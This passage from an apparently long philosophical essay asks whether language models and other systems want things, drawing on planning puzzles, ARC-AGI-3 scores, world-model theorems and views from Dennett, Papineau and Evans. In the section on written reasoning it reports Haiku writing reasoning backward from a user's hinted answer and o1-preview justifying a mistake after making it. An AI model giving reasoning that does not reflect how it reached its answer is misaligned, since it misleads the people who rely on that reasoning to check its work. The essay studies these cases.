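They then put two goal blocks in each stack, so the hand could no longer clear each stack separately. Gemini solved about 58 percent of these puzzles, the same as before, but the share it solved in the fewest steps fell from 21 to 10 percent, and its working plans were typically 25 to 35 percent longer than necessary. The 21 percent seems inconsistent with the paper's claim that successful plans in the basic version were nearly always the shortest. Still, the drop suggests that Gemini had learned an efficient routine for separate stacks and used a cruder one when it didn't apply. The cruder routine still reached the goal, so a model with a few general routines can show wide counterfactual breadth.

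### Stored answers and stored procedures

If models rely on routines from their training, it matters what they store. Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated how much individual training documents influenced models' answers to factual questions and to three kinds of simple mathematical problem. They compared the two groups of questions in models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using a sample of 2.5 billion tokens of training text.

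For factual questions, the documents that influenced a model's answers mostly differed from question to question. For mathematical problems of the same kind, a document that influenced one answer often had a similar influence on the others. These documents often showed how to get a solution, with a formula or code. A page that works out the slope of one line would therefore help a model find the slope of any line.

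Ruis and colleagues describe this as "unlike retrieval". That is true of finished answers, but in this report's terms the model may still retrieve a procedure, which it then has to apply to new numbers. Their method is also limited because it estimates influence without retraining the model and samples only a small part of the training text.

Later experiments changed the training data. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) trained models on sequences generated by simple algorithms and found that particular kinds of sequence strengthened particular abilities. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on such data before training them on ordinary language, code or mathematics, and reports that this helped them learn from the later material. The abstract sequences contain no facts about the world, so whatever carried over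 must have been more general than answers to later questions, such as ways of copying, ordering or combining items.

### Working written out before the answer

Reasoning models supplement stored procedures by using their own text as a workspace. In the three-block puzzle, a model might write that it will put A on B first, list where each block would then be, identify that B is now stuck under A, and start again with B on C. It uses the goal in the prompt and the outcomes it has written down for each action to reject one plan and choose another. This is on-the-spot means-end computation even if training has made every sentence a habit, just as a step table with a writable memory does such computation when it searches for a route.

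Some of these habits are easy to identify. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) sorts the sentences in such reasoning into kinds. Some set out the next step, some confirm a result, and others question what the model has just written, typically after "Wait" or "Hold on". The paper argues that models can already reason before they have special training for it, and that the training teaches them when to do so.

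A model could also choose its answer first and then write reasoning to match, so that the written reasoning played no part in finding the answer. The amount of reasoning suggests that it often does help. On disguised Blocksworld, o1-preview wrote more of it when the shortest plan was longer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes wrote up to its limit of 65,536 tokens on disguised tasks. In Apple's comparison, reasoning also improved results on medium-sized puzzles. But writing out steps is not enough if a model hasn't been trained to use them well. When Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4 note the state of the blocks before and after each action, it solved 54 of the 600 puzzles with misleading words, compared with 26 when it wrote only the plan, and it hardly improved on the plain puzzles.

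A stricter test is to alter the written steps and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. The model's answer depended heavily on the written steps in some tasks and very little in others. Lindsey and colleagues, whose rabbit couplet showed Haiku writing toward a chosen word, also found a case in which Haiku worked backward from an answer. They gave it a problem that required the cosine of a large number, which it could not compute, and said they had worked out an answer by hand. Haiku wrote down a value for the cosine that would lead to their answer, and its internal features showed that it had derived this value from the hint.

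A model can also justify a mistake after making it. In one wrong plan, o1-preview wrote that block A was on block C because A was on B and B was on C. Written reasoning probably matters most when a model can't find the answer in a single pass, as in long puzzles, and least when the answer is easy to find or the prompt suggests one.

### Games without instructions

Blocksworld puzzles state the goal and the rules, even in disguise, but the turn-based games in ARC-AGI-3 state neither. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests for AI, released them in March 2026. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player has to explore, work out what the actions do and what counts as success, and then plan. The games avoid language and need no specialist knowledge, and people can solve all of them. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which announced the design, explains that the scoring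 measures how efficiently a player uses actions. Someone who wins by trying everything therefore scores lower than someone who quickly grasps the game.

Nobody could write a table of moves for games they had never seen, and the low early scores suggested that models had little besides such tables to draw on. The paper's April revision gave the best score at release as 0.50 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6, while the March version had given 0.37 percent, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Scores then rose quickly. The foundation reported 30.16 percent for Claude Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and 62.7 percent for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

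On the same day, the foundation published a score of 99.9 percent for GPT-6 Astra. The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that shows a model the game, records play and passes on its actions. The 62.7 percent comes from the foundation's Standard harness, which treats every company's model alike. The 99.9 percent comes from its Provider Adapter harness, which let GPT-6 Astra use features that OpenAI had designed for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. The score measures efficiency, and the foundation bases the maximum on human play. The 99.9 percent is not comparable with the earlier scores, and the foundation uses the Standard figure to compare models. It also does not claim that the result makes GPT-6 Astra a general intelligence. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) similarly holds that researchers should compare agents only under identical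 conditions. It treats even changing the game's description or leaving out its images as creating a different environment.

A model can't score well on unfamiliar games by recalling stored moves, but it could do so with a stored way of exploring. It may have learned to try each action once, note what changes and test a guess about the goal, and that routine would work in many games. But facts about a particular game can't come from training, and the model can keep them only in the record of play, because its parameters don't change during the game. If the harness drops the note that a certain key opens doors, the model has to find that out again, and the extra actions lower its score.

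## What the cases share, and three views of what varied means require

In every case so far, varied behavior serves an end or looks as if it does. The table compares the cases by how many situations the behavior covers, when means were matched to ends, what changes when the goal changes, and what makes the behavior fail.

| Case | Counterfactual breadth | When the means-end work took place | Effect of one change of goal | What breaks the performance |
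|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block's robot | Every situation, until its table ends | Beforehand, by the programmers | None, unless rows already cover the new goal | Running past the last row |
| Chess endgame table | Every position in the endgame | Mostly while a program built the table | None, for most changes | A rule that the builders left out |
| Rat after brief training | Pressing or not pressing | At the lever | Pressing falls without new practice | Long practice, or a signal before every trial |
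| Rat after long training | Pressing or not pressing | Not at the lever | None until the rat learns again | Food that has lost its value |
| Jazz soloist | Wide within a style | Phrases in practice, choice of phrase probably on stage | Probably a different phrase | Not tested |
| Leela without outside search | Most chess positions | In training and, in hard positions, at the board | None, since its input omits the winning condition | Rare sacrifices that look unsafe |
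| Sokoban network | New levels, some much larger | During play | A moved target changes the route | New rules, such as pulling boxes |
| Haiku's couplets | A planned word in about half the poems examined | Before the line, in those poems | An edited target changes the words leading to it | Not known |
| Reasoning models on planning puzzles | Wide and growing | General methods in training, particular plans in written working | A new plan | Very long plans, or notes that drop out of view |

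A system's breadth doesn't depend on whether it computes its actions beforehand or as it acts. Block's robot has the widest breadth but computes nothing as it acts, while the briefly trained rat does compute as it acts but has only one lever. Tables fail in situations their builders didn't cover, whereas planners fail when their model of the world is wrong or the plan is too long to work out.

People who accept all these facts can still disagree about which of the systems want anything. The breadth view requires only that a system would reach the goal in a wide range of circumstances. The computation view also requires the system to work out the means when it acts. The single-state view requires one internal state to explain many of the system's responses.

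### The breadth view

Philosophers call the general position behind the breadth view interpretationism. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever has to be true for those actions to promote them. Its internal structure doesn't directly matter. The best-known defenders of interpretationism are Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett.

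Dennett's intentional stance is a method of predicting what a system will do by working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation and assuming it will act accordingly. In "True Believers" (1981), he imagined Martians who could predict every movement on Earth from physics alone, including each movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he ordered 500 shares. Dennett argued that they would still miss a real pattern unless they saw that countless other movements would have placed the same order. On his view, this pattern, means-variability, exists whatever produces it inside the stockbroker.

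Adam Shimi, who was studying the risks of AI systems that pursue goals, came to a similar position for practical reasons. He wanted to predict whether such systems would be safe and competitive. Since safety and competitiveness depend only on what a system does, he argued that goal-directedness should too. Otherwise, two systems could be equally safe and competitive but differ in goal-directedness. Critics replied that a predictor can be useful without matching what it predicts this closely. Knowing whether people are angry helps us judge whether they are safe to be around, but two equally angry people may not be equally safe if one is tired and goes to bed. Another critic said that goals cause behavior, so we shouldn't define them by their effects.

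In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi called his earlier writing confused and endorsed Dennett's stance. He still thinks we care about goal-directedness because of a range of possible behaviors. But he doesn't deny that systems have beliefs and desires, and he thinks looking inside a system is probably the only practical way to find out what it would do.

The breadth view implies that Block's robot wants milk as much as a person making the same movements does. Anyone who agrees with Block that his conversation machine has no intelligence will find this hard to accept. Richard Ngo, in a discussion with Shimi, thought that such examples should count for little. He doubted that anyone could build two generally intelligent systems with the same behavior unless the systems thought in much the same way. An infinite table would be an exception in theory, but arguments about infinite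 tables often mislead us about finite systems. A rocket engine and a door handle would have the same length if they traveled at the speed of light, he said, but a rocket builder doesn't need a concept of length that covers that case. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* adds the practical point that a perfect table could imitate an agent, but real models have limited memory.

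Ngo's reply is convincing for systems that handle an open-ended range of situations. It doesn't cover small worlds, where systems with different mechanisms often behave identically, as the two tic-tac-toe players do. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* conjectures that the two kinds of goal-directedness go together once goals are complicated enough and environments diverse enough, so that a system that behaves as if it has a goal also represents that goal and searches for ways to reach it. The essay leaves open how much "cached optimization" a system could store as rules of thumb. The strong play of the chess network that learned from Stockfish's estimates suggests that it could store a great deal.

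### A theorem about agents with many goals

A mathematical result seems to limit how far an agent can get on stored responses. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to reach a sufficiently varied set of goals must have encoded a model of its environment. They were answering the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had argued that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behavior doesn't need an internal one.

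The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. An action in one state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and a world model here is an estimate of all these probabilities. A goal consists of sub-goals to reach in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth n is the length of the longest sequence. The agent's failure rate δ (delta) measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent succeeds at every goal at least 90 percent as often as the best agent could.

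The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a lever drops a pellet on 30 percent of pulls, but the researcher doesn't know this number. The researcher gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways: step left and then get at most 20 pellets from the next 100 pulls, or step right and then get more than 20. The agent can't influence the lever, so it can only pick the likelier alternative and keep pulling. A good agent steps right, since more than 20 pellets will drop about 98 percent of the time. If the researcher raises the dividing line to 40, a good agent steps left. The agent switches sides when the dividing line is near 30, so the researcher can infer that the lever drops a pellet on about 30 percent of pulls.

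For a true probability p, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With p at 0.3 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of depth 100 and about 0.007 for goals of depth 10,000. An agent that reaches long sequences of sub-goals must therefore have encoded an accurate model, even if it often fails. The exception is an agent whose goals always concern the very next step. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody could recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it chose perfectly.

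Later work removed some of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) proved a similar result for environments that the agent can't fully observe but that return to a starting point.

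A huge table with a row for every combination of goal and history would satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues define an agent as any mapping from histories and goals to actions, however it works. If the rows hold good choices, the researcher with the lever can query the table and recover the 30 percent just as before. The table contains a world model in the sense that a printed tide table contains information about the moon's motion, which a reader could work out from the times of high water.

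Such a table needn't be huge, because the proof uses only a small set of n goals, not every goal of depth n. For the lever, a table needs one row for each dividing line from 0 to 100, with "left" or "right" in each, and a rule to go back and pull again. These 101 rows encode the lever's odds, though the number 0.3 isn't written anywhere. If the odds changed to 50 percent, someone would have to correct about twenty rows, whereas a planner would only have to change one number.

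A table covering every goal would be impossibly large. In a world with two states and two actions, an agent can have 48 kinds of sub-goal, and pairs of these make 2,304 sequences. Since a goal may offer a choice among any of these sequences, more than 10^693 goals are possible, though many are equivalent. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. An agent that can reach goals from anywhere in such a range must therefore compress what it stores.

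Richens and colleagues prove that a capable agent's policy encodes a model of the consequences of its actions but, as they say themselves, not that the agent plans with it. Like the argument from origin, the theorem implies that the knowledge behind flexible behavior must have come from somewhere. This gives the breadth view some support, since enough breadth guarantees information about the world. But it does not show that the agent works out the means for itself, so it does not support the view that wanting requires this.

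### The computation view

The best argument for the computation view comes from David Papineau's "The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning" (2001). Papineau argued that a creature without means-end reasoning can still respond to its surroundings and needs, give priority to the most urgent need, and learn from reward. Each of its dispositions embodies a fact about the world. An animal's disposition to eat apples when hungry, for example, embodies the fact that apples relieve hunger. But that fact guides only one kind of action, and the animal can't combine it with other facts. For Papineau, means-end reasoning requires a creature to represent general facts about what leads to what and use them to arrive at actions that neither learning nor evolution has already attached to the situation.

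Suppose an animal has learned to shake trees when it is hungry, because apples fall, and to throw stones at dogs, because the dogs leave. One day a dog corners it under an apple tree, with no stones nearby. The animal has all the information it needs to shake the tree and throw the apples, but it will do so only if it can combine the two facts rather than just repeat the two habits. A lookup table could contain the right response, but only because someone else had already combined the facts.

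This gives the computation view a better basis than the feeling that lookup tables are stupid. Someone who wants the dog to leave will use whatever they know that might make it go, including things they learned for other purposes. Patrick Butlin draws a related distinction in "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency" (2024). He argues that artificial systems that learn from reward can have a minimal kind of agency, but that systems that use a model to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

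An objection to the computation view is that much skilled human action might not count as goal pursuit. A fast ball in cricket reaches the batter in about half a second, too little time to compare strokes by their likely results. Fluent speakers and experienced drivers also rely on routines, and a jazz soloist may play a phrase exactly as rehearsed. Yet the batter clearly wants to score runs, and people don't stop wanting to get home once they know the way.

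Papineau discussed this problem in his writing on sport, including *Knowing the Score* (2017). He held that a batter decides beforehand how to play, perhaps cautiously because the team only needs to survive until the end of the day. This intention changes which strokes the batter produces automatically. The batter computes the strategy in advance and retrieves the strokes while following it.

The reply is plausible, but it drops the requirement that the agent work out the means at the moment of action. Someone who studies the map at breakfast and then drives from memory still wants to reach the office, even though the planning was done offline, like the computation behind a chess table. The driver's ability to work out another route if a road were closed seems to matter, as does the fact that the wish to reach the office still controls what the driver does. The computation view is most defensible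 as a claim about an ability that the agent can use when its routines fail. In that form, it includes the batter, but also any system that mostly retrieves its responses and can plan when it has to.

### The single-state view

The single-state view comes from a debate about what speakers know when they understand a language. In "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), the philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates (words such as "bald" or "happy"), whose hundred sentences each join one name to one predicate. One speaker could learn the meaning of each sentence separately, while another could learn the twenty words and how to combine them. Both would understand every sentence the same way, so what they understand doesn't show how they learned it.

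Evans said that the speakers differ in what explains their understanding. The speaker who learned the words has one state for each word, and the state for the name "Ada" helps explain the understanding of all ten sentences about Ada. The speaker who learned the sentences has a separate state for each of the hundred sentences. If an eleventh name enters the language, the first speaker needs only one new fact to understand ten more sentences, whereas the second needs ten. If an injury destroys what the first speaker knows about "Ada", that speaker stops understanding all ten sentences at once, whereas an injury could make the second speaker lose one of them and keep the other nine.

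Martin Davies developed this account in "Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory" (1987). He required the causes inside the speaker to have the same structure as the theory that describes what the speaker knows. If the theory derives ten results from one rule, a single state should be a common cause of the ten corresponding responses, so changing that state should change all ten. Researchers could therefore test for internal differences even between speakers who currently respond in the same way.

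The account also applies to goals. Someone who wants milk walks to the shop, asks a neighbor, notices a passing milk van, and feels annoyed when the shelf is empty. If the radio announces that the milk is contaminated, all of this changes at once, because a single state was causing it. The person also immediately uses new information about how to get milk, such as news that the garage sells it. Block's robot has no single state that causes its behavior in this way.

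The account needs refining because a table can also have a single goal setting. Suppose the robot has a dial that selects either a set of rows for milk or a set for bread. Turning the dial changes every later response, so the dial looks like the kind of state that Evans described. But it only selects rows that somebody has already filled in, and a setting for eggs does nothing if nobody wrote those rows. The minimax player, by contrast, has payoffs that specify what counts as success, and it can use payoffs that nobody prepared for. A fair test would therefore set the state to a new value and check whether many different responses shift appropriately. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* likewise proposes tests that intervene on a system to distinguish the appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores and stabilizes information about it.

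Evans also gave a reason to require varied responses. He thought tacit knowledge of grammar was not belief, because it serves only one purpose, understanding sentences, whereas a belief can serve many purposes when it combines with other beliefs and desires. For example, a rat made ill by a food simply avoids it, but a person who believes the food is poisonous might avoid it, give it to an enemy, or take small doses to build up resistance. What Adams and Dickinson's rats had learned about the pellets affected both their eating and their pressing. That is more variety than Evans allowed rats, but far less than a person's belief about poison can produce.

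The single-state view fits the cases better than the other two. It can count the batter, whose intention selects the strokes, without requiring any calculation as the ball arrives. It excludes Block's robot without relying on its size. It also counts the briefly trained rat to a small extent and excludes the rat whose pressing no longer depends on the food. Its weakness is that it sets no minimum number of responses that a state must explain. Two are few, but any threshold would be arbitrary, so wanting probably comes in degrees on this view, as it does on Bennett's.

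### What language models would have to do

According to the memorization objection, language models only store answers and apply shallow rules of thumb to new questions, so they don't represent the world. Goldstein and Levinstein reject this objection. They argue that if representing something only means carrying information about it, a memorized answer represents it too. If representation requires reasoning or a general model, they argue, the evidence shows that networks have more than memorized answers. For example, a network trained only on Othello games with three of the four possible opening moves did equally well in games with the fourth.

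Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, agree that language models are not literally machines like Block's. The models memorize some passages word for word, but their capacity for this is limited, and they produce text that was not in their training data. A more careful skeptic says that models interpolate, succeeding on tasks close to their training examples and often failing on tasks further away. Millière and Buckner warn that a model may pass a test by exploiting superficial patterns, or fail it for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

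Even if a model has representations, it may not want anything. Goldstein and Levinstein think this depends on whether models have stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence inconclusive. Coding agents, language models that can edit files and run programs, provide some of the best evidence for such dispositions. A coding agent divides a task into parts, tests its work, and tries something else when a plan fails. But a user sets its goal, and it usually starts a new session without any memory of the last. Its behavior also reflects its original training, later adjustments and the user's instructions, with no clear order of priority among them.

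The most serious problem, in their view, is that small changes in wording can greatly change what a model does. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a different agent with its own desires, such as winning at chess or finishing a poem. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might lie behind all the variation. The second reply risks explaining any behavior, like the claim that the tic-tac-toe table wants to follow its entries. To avoid this, it would need to predict something specific, for example that a model would abandon its usual answer whenever it learned that the user would prefer another.

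On the breadth view, a coding agent wants a program to pass its tests if it would keep finding ways to make it pass when files were missing, tools failed, or the user phrased the request differently. It does not matter whether the agent works out these ways or has already learned them all. If a slight rewording made it give up or pursue something else, it would have at most a narrow desire that lasted for one conversation.

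In "Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?" (2024), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald show what accepting this view would involve. They defend the idea that a model could be like a library, which passes on what people have written without having beliefs or desires of its own. Even new sentences could inherit their meaning from human text. But a model can also invent a name for something that nobody has named and use it to refer to that thing, which is harder to explain this way. One solution is that the model intends to refer to the thing, which interpretationists can easily accept if beliefs and desires explain the model's behavior well. Lederman and Mahowald stress that this would not make the model conscious or even intelligent, since interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires.

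On the computation view, a language model wants something only if it can choose actions by considering where they would lead. Reasoning models often appear to do this in their written work on block puzzles. A fluent first answer that came from a memorized phrase would not count, unless the model could also work out an alternative when that phrase failed. Butlin's "Machine Learning, Functions and Goals" (2022) adds a condition about training. He argues that learning from reward can produce agents because it is sensitive to what a system's outputs bring about later, while learning to give a better output for each separate input can't. Language models first learn to predict text, which doesn't meet this condition, but many then learn from reward as well. If Butlin is right, this later training matters more to whether a model is an agent than the large amount of text it has read.

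On the single-state view, researchers would have to find a state that represents the goal, change it, and see whether the model's behavior changed in many ways at once. For the coding agent, a single edit should change the files it opened, the tests it ran, its explanation of its work, and its response to an obstacle that nobody had prepared for. The edits that Lindsey and colleagues made to the target word in Haiku's couplets came closest to this, but each changed only one line of verse, a small part of what one state explains in a person who wants milk.

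Finding such a state might not be enough. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that we can't distinguish attitudes that differ only in how they vary with circumstances by looking inside a model. For example, a lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that a client is innocent without believing it, and we have to see what the lawyer does when the stakes change to tell which attitude it is. Friedman and Duede suspect that the same applies to desire. They discuss an account by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, on which a system desires something if it meets enough conditions on a list, such as acting to bring it about, taking pleasure in it, believing it good, and paying attention to information about it. Researchers would probably have to observe a model's choices in many settings to check such a list, even if they could read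 everything inside the model.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises a more basic problem for all three views. It argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on how the researcher describes the goal. If a mouse runs toward some cheese, it may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. In a maze with no cheese, every path is equally good, so a researcher can't tell a mouse looking for cheese from one wandering about. The paper concludes that a measure of goal-directedness only shows how well a formal model fits the system.

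The breadth view is compatible with much of this, since Dennett held that we ascribe desires by finding the description that best predicts behavior. The problem is harder for the single-state view, because a state that changes many responses may still fit several descriptions of the goal. Before any edit, Haiku might have been trying to write "rabbit", to rhyme with "grab it", or to give the user a good poem. Experiments can sometimes distinguish between these goals. If the user asked for a couplet that didn't rhyme, a model that was only trying to rhyme would still do so, while one that was trying to satisfy the user would stop. But an experimenter can only test the descriptions that someone has thought of, so a finer distinction may always remain untested.
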